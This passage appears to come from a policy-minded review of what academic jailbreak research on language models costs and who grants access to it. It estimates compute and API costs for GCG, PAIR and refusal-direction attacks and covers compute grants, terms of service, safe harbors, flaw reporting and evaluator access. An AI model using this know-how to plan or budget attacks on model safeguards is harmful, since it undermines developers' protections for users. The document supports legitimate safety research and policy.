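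The time t can be estimated from the size of the model. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A prompt with its suffix and target reply comes to perhaps 100 tokens, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 trillion operations per candidate. Nvidia's A100, a card common in universities, can do at most 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the software achieves a third of that, each candidate takes about 14 milliseconds:

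$$H = \frac{1 \times 500 \times 512 \times 0.014}{3600} \approx 1 \text{ hour}$$

A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 1.1 hours. Computing the gradient adds under 1%, because it happens only once per step. The text before the suffix doesn't change, so the software can reuse its computation for that part, which might halve the total time. Badly tuned software or an older card could easily double the time.

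At an hour each, finding 100 separate suffixes takes 100 card-hours, or about four days on one card. Cloud rental prices vary a lot, but at $2 an hour this would cost $200. A single suffix meant to work on many requests takes longer to find. Zou and colleagues used 25 requests, and testing every candidate on all of them would take up to 25 hours, or 50 if the search covered two models. They added the requests one at a time, which takes somewhat less time.

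Researchers have found ways to use the weights with less computation. Winninger and colleagues run the model only up to the last layer they target, since their search doesn't need the model's reply. If that layer is a third of the way through the model, the search would do about a third of GCG's arithmetic per candidate.

Finding the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, takes even less computing. Averaging the activations on 256 instructions takes 256 passes through the model, or a few seconds at the speed assumed above. Choosing the best layer and checking the result take longer, but an ordinary university group could afford the whole procedure. White-box access therefore makes some attacks possible with very little computing, and it is mainly attacks that search for a working prompt that need a lot.

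### How costs have changed since 2023

OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 when it opened the model's API in March 2023. The 7.4 million tokens that PAIR uses on 100 requests would have cost $222 to $445 at those prices, compared with $59 to $297 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Input prices have fallen much further than output prices, and reasoning has increased the amount of output, so an attack on the best available model may cost more in 2026 than it did in 2023.

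Prices have also moved in both directions during 2026. Anthropic cut the price of its Fable models from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40 with version 5.2, and OpenAI made the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's price for Gemini 4 Argon doubled on 1 December when a promotion ended, and its price for Gemini 3.7 Flash will double on 1 January 2027. A cost estimate in a grant application written in the spring could be off by a factor of two by the time the credits arrive.

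Using a cheaper version of the same model affects the cost more than any of these changes. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, so PAIR with 2,000 tokens of reasoning per reply would cost at most about $250 on Sol and $1,000 on Astra. A student with one grant therefore has good reason to attack the smaller model.

#### Open and closed models compared

Xu and colleagues reported that all 13 attacks together took about 39 minutes per request on Llama 3 8B, or 65 hours for 100 requests. On one rented card at $2 an hour, that would cost about $130. The same attacks use 74 million tokens, which would cost between $595 and $2,976 on GPT-6.2 Astra, not counting reasoning tokens. By this rough comparison, the closed model is about 5 to 23 times as expensive. The gap would be narrower if some of the running time was spent on helper models that the researchers reached through an API.

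This is better evidence of open models' cost advantage than the price of any single attack. Trying one cheap method on GPT-6.2 Astra costs a few dollars, but most new attack papers compare many methods, and using Llama for those comparisons saves hundreds or thousands of dollars.

Attacks that use similar numbers of tokens can take very different amounts of time. DrAttack, which splits a request into parts, and PAP, which rewrites it as persuasion, both used about 13,700 tokens per request, but DrAttack took 283 seconds and PAP took 48. A researcher with free API credits would use about the same amount of credit on either, while someone renting a GPU by the hour would pay about six times as much for DrAttack.

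#### What is still expensive

Attacks that must query the target thousands of times in sequence are the most expensive. The EPFL search used 60% of all the tokens in the tests by Xu and colleagues, though it also had the highest success rate on Llama 3 8B, which may justify some of the expense. CodeAttacker needed about 1,500 tokens per success on that model, compared with 8,600 for ReNeLLM, 200,000 for PAIR and 458,000 for the EPFL search. A researcher who only wants to show that a model can fail has little reason to use the more expensive methods, although they may reveal weaknesses that a fixed template misses.

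Repeating an attack multiplies each of these costs. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts for each of 12 questions and measured the standard deviation of the results, which is 0 when all ten have the same outcome and at most 0.5. PAIR averaged 0.31 and ReNeLLM 0.44, so a single run of either may give a misleading result. The EPFL search averaged 0.03, so it may need only one run. Ten runs of PAIR on GPT-6.2 Astra would cost between about $590 and $2,970, not counting reasoning.

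Resampling a plain request is expensive on closed models too. The 2023 study that kept the best of 392 replies used open models. At 500 tokens per reply, making that many tries for each of 100 requests would cost about $2,000 on the three closed models. With an open model, the software can generate many replies at once on a single GPU.

### The NAIRR pilot

The largest American attempt to supply academics with computing is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024, shortly before a deadline in President Biden's executive order on AI. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* described it as a two-year "proof of concept" involving 11 federal agencies and 25 private partners. Supporters argued that most academics could not get the computing they needed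 for AI research.

The partners pledged very different things:

| Partner | Pledge | Use for jailbreak research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and societal impacts, and up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions | Pays for attacks on closed models |
| Anthropic | API access to Claude for ten researchers on climate-related projects | None, unless a climate project happened to involve it |
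| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, with access to OpenAI's models | Pays for both open and closed models |
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing | Runs open-weight models |
| Meta | Collaboration on research with its Llama models | Supports work on models that anyone could already download |

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) offered open-source tools, including some for robustness against adversarial attacks. Google proposed to work with the pilot on competitions and the red teaming of models, and the Department of Energy gave time on its Summit supercomputer.

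OpenAI's $1 million pledge was the closest to jailbreak research, though it was small compared with Microsoft's and Nvidia's. It would pay for 1,000 grants of the size that OpenAI gives through its own program. It would also pay for more than 3,000 PAIR studies of 100 requests each without reasoning, even if every token cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's output.

The conditions on the gifts affected what researchers could study. Anthropic's contribution did not cover safety research, so a researcher who wanted to attack Claude had to apply to Anthropic directly or pay for access with other funds. OpenAI's pledge explicitly covered safety and did not rule out attacks. Nvidia's computing had no restriction on subject, but it was useful mainly to people with a model they could run themselves.

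Applicants use a single NAIRR portal, and NSF coordinates the allocations. NAIRR has supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students, and it now involves 13 federal agencies besides NSF and 28 other partners. The $50 million that Microsoft and Nvidia pledged would come to about $83,000 per project if divided evenly among 600. Actual awards vary, and spending may differ from the pledges, but this average is far above $1,000 in API credits.

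One of NAIRR's four goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust". NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes a security project close to jailbreaking, in which doctoral students at the University of Utah use DeltaAI, a supercomputer in Illinois, to test the reliability, robustness and trustworthiness of compressed language models. Their work could help other researchers judge whether results from a compressed model apply to the full-size version.

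NAIRR's component for "secure" research is meant to let researchers work safely with private data such as medical records, and it has little to do with attacks. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead it.

#### NAIRR in late 2026

Government Executive (2026) reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF has kept it going and is making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) to set up and run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to NSF, the centre will run the portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that provide computing, data and models.

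The award is $7 million a year and pays mostly for coordination. Computing will still depend heavily on what agencies and companies choose to contribute. NAIRR also has no basis in law. MeriTalk reported that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill earlier in 2026 to establish it in law.

### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, influenced the early attack papers more directly than any government scheme did. It gives academics who study machine learning safety free time on its cluster of a few hundred Nvidia A100 cards. The center decides who gets access, not the companies whose models the researchers attack.

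Zou and colleagues thanked the centre for the use of its computing cluster in many of their experiments with GCG, the most widely used white-box attack. Two of them, Andy Zou and Zifan Wang, also listed the centre as an affiliation. HarmBench, one of the main benchmarks for comparing attacks, had several authors from the centre.

The computing doesn't seem to have steered these researchers towards jailbreaks, since people at the centre wanted to study them anyway. They could probably also have done the work without it. By the estimate above, GCG's tests on 100 requests each for Vicuna-7B and Llama 2-7B took about 200 card-hours, or $400 at $2 an hour. The three rival methods, the universal suffixes and the failed versions that researchers try before they publish would have multiplied that figure. Free cards let researchers run many experiments that fail, and developing a new attack probably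 involves more failures than testing an old one.

### British and European machines

Britain's public AI Research Resource gives researchers free time on two main machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each faster than an A100. Dawn in Cambridge has about 1,000 Intel cards. In the European Union, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a public body, funds supercomputers with member states and allocates time on them through open calls. These machines include LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 GH200 chips.

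Any of these machines could run the GCG example in minutes if one group had all of it. But researchers usually have to apply for time, and someone with one good GPU might finish 100 suffixes before their application is reviewed. For small studies, a public supercomputer therefore mostly helps people who have no GPU. Dawn and LUMI use Intel and AMD hardware respectively, while researchers have written most attack code for Nvidia GPUs, so a group may have to adapt its software before using them.

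These machines supply card-hours, which researchers can't use to run closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. NAIRR is unusual in offering both card-hours and credits for closed models. Elsewhere, a group with a large public allocation and no API budget can study only models with downloadable weights. Public computing may therefore have strengthened the preference for open models, even though no government scheme was designed to do this.

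The support a group can get also depends on where it is based. NAIRR is for researchers based in the United States. Xu and colleagues, mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, paid for their work partly with grants from China's national science foundation and public bodies in Shanghai. They ran more than 48,000 attack attempts on ten models, five of them closed.

### What free computing did not cover

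Free schemes made small experiments easier, but large open models are still expensive to attack. A 70-billion-parameter model needs ten times as many operations per token as a 7-billion one, so each GCG suffix takes about ten card-hours and 100 suffixes take about 1,000. At $2 per card-hour, that would cost $2,000.

For the largest models, memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Even at one byte each, DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take up nine 80 GB cards, and gradients need a good deal of additional memory. The model activates only about 37 billion parameters for each token, so the arithmetic for one suffix would take about five card-hours if every card were fully busy, but a group would still have to reserve nine or more linked cards.

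Training a model against attacks uses far more computing than attacking it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps, with eight new GCG suffixes at each step, would take 16,000 card-hours, or nearly two years on one card and $32,000 at $2 an hour. When Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to resist GCG, they avoided most of this cost by keeping a pool of suffixes and slightly improving some of them at each step instead of starting afresh. This made the defence practical, but the model trained against weaker attacks than a full search would have produced.

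Training an attacker against a closed model is also expensive, because the researcher has to pay for the target's output. If a researcher used the method by Liu and colleagues and tried all 9,000 strategies once on GPT-6.2 Astra, with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token reply each time, the output alone would cost $900. One training run would use nearly all of a $1,000 grant, and the researcher would still need a graphics card for the attacker model.

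## When access is refused, suspended or withdrawn

A researcher who can pay to attack a closed model still needs the company to keep the account open. Violating a company's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its models, also breaches the terms of service, so the company may close the account or sue. Most jailbreak research violates these policies by design, because an experiment succeeds only when the model writes something the policy forbids. Researchers with good motives are exempt only if the company has written an exception for research.

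In the United States, a company could also sue under two statutes, as Longpre and colleagues explained in 2024. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers computer access that the owner did not authorise, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers getting around technical measures that protect copyrighted works. Neither law clearly applies to a jailbreak, in which the attacker sends text through an ordinary account. Longpre and colleagues cite no case of an AI company suing an academic over a jailbreak. Their closest example is OpenAI's response to a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*, in which the company argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

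Losing an account is the more realistic danger. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it said that human reviewers and automated systems looked for misuse and that violations could lead to warnings, suspensions or bans. Anthropic acts when violations reach a certain rate, so a group may send prohibited requests for months without trouble and then lose access during an experiment, which also cuts off every other project on the account.

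### What seven companies allowed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven companies in early 2024. They checked whether each company promised not to take legal action against researchers and how it treated customers it accused of breaking the rules.

| Company | Legal protection for researchers | Explained its enforcement in detail | Gave users some reason for a block | Had an appeals process |
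|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, extended to model safety in January 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Yes | None found |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | None found |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws only | No | No | None found |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but its usage policy allowed attacks | No | No | None found |

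The promises for security research covered traditional problems such as breaking into someone else's account. Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so their promises gave researchers little protection in a dispute with either company. Meta's terms applied even to downloaded models. Its Llama 2 licence ends if the user relies on the model's outputs in certain intellectual property lawsuits, although Meta cannot delete the user's copy.

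Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had suspended the most researchers, while OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Companies did not refund suspended users, who could lose hundreds of dollars, and some blocked their payment cards and email addresses to stop them from opening another account.

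The researchers also said that some people waited for others to publish an attack before trying anything similar, and that some shared sensitive findings only with personal contacts, which makes results harder to reproduce. Nobody was sure when to warn a company or whether to publish the prompts. Fear of suspension may therefore have affected what researchers published as well as what they tested.

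This is weak evidence of how often companies punish jailbreak research. It comes from the same informal discussions as the complaint about favouritism, and Longpre and colleagues give no count of suspensions or of researchers who worked undisturbed. They withheld most details to protect people's anonymity. The one case they describe concerns copyright. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper and had shown that its system could reproduce copyrighted images.

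Several of the paper's authors had attacked commercial models. Patrick Chao and Alexander Robey had worked on PAIR, and Yi Zeng on the fine-tuning attack against GPT-3.5. The terms of service did not stop these academics from attacking OpenAI's models in 2023. They may have stopped others, but finding out would require a survey that included researchers who abandoned such projects.

### Legal and technical safe harbors

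Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. One was a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The company would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the copyright statute, and waive the parts of its own terms that forbid the research. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Someone other than the company would have to be able to judge whether they had acted in good faith. The promise could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which the government decides on.

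A technical safe harbor would protect the account. In the version they set out in most detail, researchers register in advance:

1. The researcher files a form with their name, API key, institution, research topic, timeline and the prohibited subjects they expect to test.
2. If the company's monitoring flags the account, staff look for a matching form. Without one, they may suspend the account as usual.
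3. If there is a form, staff check that the institution is a recognised one, that the violations fit the stated topic and dates, and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
4. If staff still want to suspend the account, they contact the researcher's institution or supervisor and explain why. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in about 30 days.

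Companies have good reason to be wary of exemptions, because they have to stop people who want help with crimes, and those people can also call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, so anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. Judging conduct afterward works well for lawsuits but is less reassuring for account access, since the company may already have supplied the harmful answers. Registration reduces this risk by linking each account to an institution that can be held responsible, but it excludes independent researchers without one. Longpre and colleagues concede that their proposal needs a fuller debate with its critics and more evidence on the trade-offs.

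In late January 2024, OpenAI responded to the early draft by adding "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its legal promise. Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, though they thought its scope was ambiguous. They had also emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy, and got no reply.

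The promise does not protect accounts, even those of researchers who hold OpenAI's free credits. OpenAI's FAQ for these researchers includes a question about what to do if "my account got banned because of the research I was doing", so the problem has probably come up more than once. They may appeal if they believe the ban was an error. That condition is awkward for people who study jailbreaks, because OpenAI may have applied its policy correctly to legitimate research. An appeal also comes too late to prevent an interruption.

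Other groups have sought legal protection for researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) makes this case to American policymakers, noting that Congress encourages protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs for outsiders to report security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for good-faith testing of AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it authorise such testing and promise not to take legal action over it. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the safe harbor builds on a 2022 US Justice Department policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

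With a standard text, companies don't each have to write their own, and researchers don't have to interpret several. But it binds only the organisations that adopt it. Anthropic's use of HackerOne to receive vulnerability reports doesn't by itself mean that the company has accepted the wording on AI research.

### Reporting a jailbreak

The proposed safe harbors require researchers to report what they find, but reporting can be difficult. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

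Researchers who find a reporting channel may not know whether it accepts jailbreaks. OpenAI has more than one form that could cover the same problem. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three in its vulnerability program and sends reports about prohibited content elsewhere. A jailbreak that only gets Gemini to write prohibited text would probably be in that last category.

The forms also collect very different information. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, has a form with 53 fields, while OpenAI's form on the platform Bugcrowd has seven. Most forms record only the name of the model. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that they also needed to know the exact version and whether the person had used the website, the API or another company's product. Without those details, developers may be unable to reproduce a jailbreak that got past one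 set of filters.

Transfer attacks add to the paperwork, because a GCG suffix that works on several companies' models needs a separate report to each company. There is little evidence that developers pass these reports on to competitors. Only three of the 12 systems, including Anthropic's, let people report anonymously, which matters to anyone who fears that a report will draw attention to their account.

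FLARE-AI is a shared form meant to solve these problems. It opens with three yes-or-no questions, on whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing or submitting such material can be a crime, so in those cases the form directs the person to the proper authorities. Other reports require only six fields, but people who want to give more detail can fill in up to 30. The reporter can keep the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases at once.

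OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design of the flaw report form, and security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They say safe harbors remain essential, since the form gives reporters no legal protection.

### Identity checks

Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves before using its most advanced models through the API, according to 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese article from June 2026 on identity checks for ChatGPT. Someone must present a physical identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it wanted to prevent unsafe use while keeping advanced AI available to developers generally.

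SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that the new policy would take effect on 8 July. A spokesperson said it applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal instead of being suspended outright. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes wider uses, including access to certain capabilities and routine checks. Users must show a government-issued photo document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept student cards or employee badges, so researchers cannot use a university ID.

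Identity checks give jailbreak researchers flagged by Anthropic a way to come forward before they lose their accounts, which Longpre and colleagues did not find there in 2024. But researchers lose their anonymity, and anyone OpenAI has banned will find it harder to start again under a new organisation. An identity document does not show why someone is sending harmful requests. For that, the company would need something like the research plan in the registration scheme.

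### Models restricted to approved users

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to some of the strongest models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the government gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, days after launching them. Its other models were not affected.

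Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. On the same day OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the government was worried about cyberattacks. OpenAI said it expected to make the model more widely available within weeks and did not want government approval to become "the long-term default".

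These restrictions delayed outside research more than they prevented it. Claude Fable 5.2 is now on general sale, and a delay of a few weeks matters little to a study that takes months. Still, outsiders could not test the models when officials were most concerned about them. The customers Anthropic could serve in June were defenders and infrastructure providers, so a university group studying jailbreaks would have had no obvious way to get access.

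Limits based on nationality would also be harder on universities than the usual limits based on location. A Chinese or Indian student at an American university meets OpenAI's country requirement for research credits. Under the June order, the same student could not have used Fable 5, and the university might have had to keep them off a shared account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

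Some outsiders are invited to test a model before its release. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave selected organisations early versions to test for dangerous abilities such as offensive hacking and planning laboratory work with viruses. Such testing can find problems before the public is exposed to them, but OpenAI decides who takes part.

### European rules on access for evaluators

The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring companies to open their models to outsiders. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to developers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting expected there to be between five and 15 of these developers.

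Companies that sign this chapter agree to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. The access covers three things:

- the most capable version on the market, judged by the risk in question;
- that version's written reasoning, where there is any;
- the version with the fewest safety measures, such as one trained to be helpful but never to refuse.

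A jailbreak researcher would attack the first version, but could also put the same requests to the last one, which doesn't refuse. Its replies would show how much dangerous help the model can give, and so how much a jailbreak really obtains. The researcher can't learn this from a judge's score alone, since a perfect score doesn't mean that a reply would help a criminal.

The code also includes a form of both safe harbors. Signatories may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. The delay may be longer in exceptional cases, for instance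 if publishing would materially increase the risk. A simple jailbreak that works on many models and has no fix might well qualify.

These terms are stronger than those OpenAI or Anthropic offers with research credits, but they protect only evaluators a company has accepted, not researchers with ordinary accounts. Companies must publish their selection criteria, but they still choose the evaluators, and the code doesn't say how many are "adequate". They can also skip this access for a model they can show is about as safe as an existing one. The tests must concern systemic risks, meaning severe harm on a large scale, so a study of whether a chatbot will write insults would not count.

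The free access itself is not a legal duty either. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may comply with the AI Act by other suitable means. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. *Article 92* also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, demand access to a model for its own evaluations, separate from any access for academics.

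The code asks companies to give outside evaluators deeper access before release, including suitable access to activations, gradients, token scores and reasoning, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025). With this access, researchers could run white-box attacks on a closed model. But a company can skip outside evaluation if its model is comparably safe to another, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The European Commission has been consulting experts on how qualified and independent these evaluators must be. Strict requirements could make the results more credible but could also exclude small university groups.

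The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of companies and civil society groups, has asked for robust safe harbor provisions in future versions of the code. The promise against retaliation already covers testing after release, so the clearest gap is the lack of protection for researchers no company has selected.

### Retired models

Researchers can also lose access because the company stops running the model. In March 2023 OpenAI told users of Codex, its model for writing code, that it would switch the service off in three days. Many academic papers relied on Codex, and without it researchers could not have repeated or extended those experiments. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept the model available to them through its Researcher Access Program. Few of those papers were about jailbreaks, but the episode showed how quickly a company could withdraw a model that researchers were studying.

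Companies now usually announce model retirements months ahead. Anthropic lets researchers ask to keep using Claude Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's research credits don't preserve access to a retired model, so anyone who wants to check a jailbreak result on GPT-5 has to do so before this month's shutdown.

Closed models can also change without being retired. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that silent updates make it nearly impossible to measure progress on closed systems. Developers often respond to a newly reported attack by adding a filter or training the model against it. This protects users but makes it hard to compare attacks tested at different times. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60% of requests in March, the company then adds a filter, and a new attack succeeds on 40% in June. The new attack looks worse, but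 it is much better if the old one would now succeed on only 10%.

Researchers can compare a new attack fairly with an older one by running both on the same day, provided the older one's code is public. Using a dated version of the model also helps, although the company may still change the filters around it. Once the company withdraws the model, only the saved replies are left. Other researchers can rescore these with a better judge, but they can't try a new attack on the old model or find out why an attack failed.

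## Which models the published papers attacked

Longpre and colleagues wrote in March 2024 that most independent testing of language models was on Meta's models, such as Llama 2, or OpenAI's, such as ChatGPT. They said researchers liked Llama because they could download it and attack it on their own machines, where no company could close their account. Researchers liked OpenAI's models, they said, because these had an API, performed well and had a huge public following.

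This testimony is informed but includes no count. It is based on the same informal discussions as their complaints about favouritism and suspended accounts, and it covers safety testing in general, including copyright and privacy as well as jailbreaks.

### Counting the targets

Two surveys give enough detail to check the claim. Wu and colleagues reviewed attack methods before comparing DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's. One of their tables has 36 rows, covering 43 papers, and shows which model families each paper attacked. The rows add up as follows:

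| Target listed | White-box attacks (13 rows) | Black-box attacks (23 rows) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 13 | 15 |
| Vicuna | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral or Mixtral | 3 | 3 |
| GPT | 0 | 21 |
| Claude (marked "C", which the table's key does not explain) | 0 | 8 |

Every white-box attack in this count ran on Llama, and none ran on GPT. Nearly every text-only attack ran on GPT, but 16 of the 23 black-box rows also include at least one open-weight model, even though text-only attacks don't require access to weights.

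The zero for GPT is too low because the table leaves out some targets. The row that includes GCG lists only Vicuna and Llama, but Zou and colleagues also tried their suffixes on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The row for Qi and colleagues lists only Llama, but their best-known experiment retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API. Wu and colleagues discuss in their text the similar attack on GPT-4 by Zhan and colleagues, but give it no row.

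The fuller lists in *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) show OpenAI targets for three more of the papers that Wu and colleagues record as attacking only open models. At least five of the 16 white-box papers therefore attacked a GPT model too. In four of the five, the researchers built the attack on open models and then tried it on GPT. The zero is correct only if it describes where researchers ran their gradient searches.

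Xia and colleagues reviewed attacks that work through the prompt, so they left out fine-tuning. They name the exact models for 67 papers, all but two of them dated 2023 or 2024. They counted more than 70 models, 75% of them open. Open models made up 61% of all uses, counting each model a paper tested as one use.

The 61% exaggerates the preference for open models, because researchers often test the same open model in several sizes. One 2023 paper tested ten open models and a single closed one. Counting papers instead of uses gives an even balance:

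| Year of paper | Papers | Closed models only | Both | Open models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 27 | 7 | 15 | 5 |
| 2024 | 38 | 5 | 26 | 7 |

Including the two earlier papers, 54 of the 67 attacked at least one closed model and 54 attacked at least one open model, so most attacked both.

Within each group, however, researchers mostly chose the same few models. Of the 54 papers with a closed target, 53 included a model from OpenAI, 15 included one from Anthropic and 13 included one from Google. Of the 54 papers with an open target, 46 included Llama 2 or Vicuna. These counts support what Longpre and colleagues said and are much better evidence than their testimony. The counts depend on which papers Xia and colleagues chose to review, and their lists sometimes include a model that wrote the attack prompts along with the models under attack. These problems could shift a few papers between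 columns, but they could hardly account for 53 out of 54. The more serious limit is that the lists stop in 2024.

### The reasons researchers gave

Few papers explain the choice of target models. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) do so in *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, a study of attacks that translate harmful questions into other languages. Their criteria were popularity and accessibility, and they describe the accessible models as ones "that offer API access, enabling extensive testing". They chose GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four versions of Vicuna.

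Li and colleagues needed an API because of the scale of their experiment. They had 365 harmful questions in nine languages, which they sent both alone and inside each of seven handwritten jailbreak templates. If they ran every combination, each model had to answer 26,280 prompts, far too many to type into a chat page. Even with an API, they limited each reply to 512 tokens to control the cost.

In this part of the study, the need for access ruled out products with only a web page, but it did not favour GPT-4 over any other model with an API. Access mattered more when Li and colleagues tested a defence that involved fine-tuning a model on safe replies. This cut the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B by 96.2%. They could not have done the same to GPT-4, because ordinary customers could not yet fine-tune it.

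Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran into the same limit in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, which tested 17 attacks on five open and three closed models. Five of the attacks, including GCG, could not run directly on the closed models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2) because they need more access than the researchers had. Researchers using these five had to choose an open model, whatever the price of an API. The other 12 attacks ran on all eight models, so researchers using them could choose either kind.

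Xia and colleagues link the frequent use of open models to the "inherent limitations" of closed ones, but they also describe the most common targets, open and closed, as popular and widely used.

Authors' remarks about what other people study are less reliable. In January 2024 Li and colleagues complained that most research had focused on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and neglected open models, and Wu and colleagues made a similar complaint about DeepSeek a year or more later. However, 20 of the 27 papers from 2023 in the lists by Xia and colleagues included an open model. Both complaints make more sense if they refer to a narrow subject, since the two earlier translation studies on those lists tested only OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek-R1 was new in 2025. Researchers also have a reason to present their own topic as neglected, so such claims in introductions are poor evidence about the whole field.

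### Who supplied the access

Acknowledgements and affiliations can show whether the help that researchers received matches the models they attacked. Five of the studies discussed in earlier sections had the following support:

| Study | Known support | Closed targets | Open targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues (GCG) | Computing from the Center for AI Safety; American military and science grants | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude 1, Claude 2 | Vicuna, Llama 2 |
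| Zhan and colleagues | Access to GPT-4 fine-tuning through a red-teaming effort with OpenAI | GPT-4 | None |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Credits from OpenAI; free access to Claude from Anthropic | Nine models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic | Six models |
| Mazeika and colleagues (HarmBench) | Several authors worked at the Center for AI Safety | Nine models | 24 models |
| Xu, Hu and colleagues (the 2026 survey of 13 attacks) | Chinese public grants | Five models | Five models |

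One of the five papers acknowledged credits or free access from companies, and another depended on special access from OpenAI. Two were linked to the Center for AI Safety, which supplies computing, and two relied at least partly on public grants.

Of these studies, the one by Andriushchenko and colleagues best fits the idea that gifts steer research. All nine of its closed targets came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both helped the team, and none came from Google. But other researchers also attacked those two companies' models more often than any other closed developer's, so the team might have picked the same models if it had paid for them itself. The effect is clearest for Zhan and colleagues, who could not have run their experiment without OpenAI's cooperation. The computing that Zou and colleagues received did not limit them to open models, and they went on to test five closed ones.

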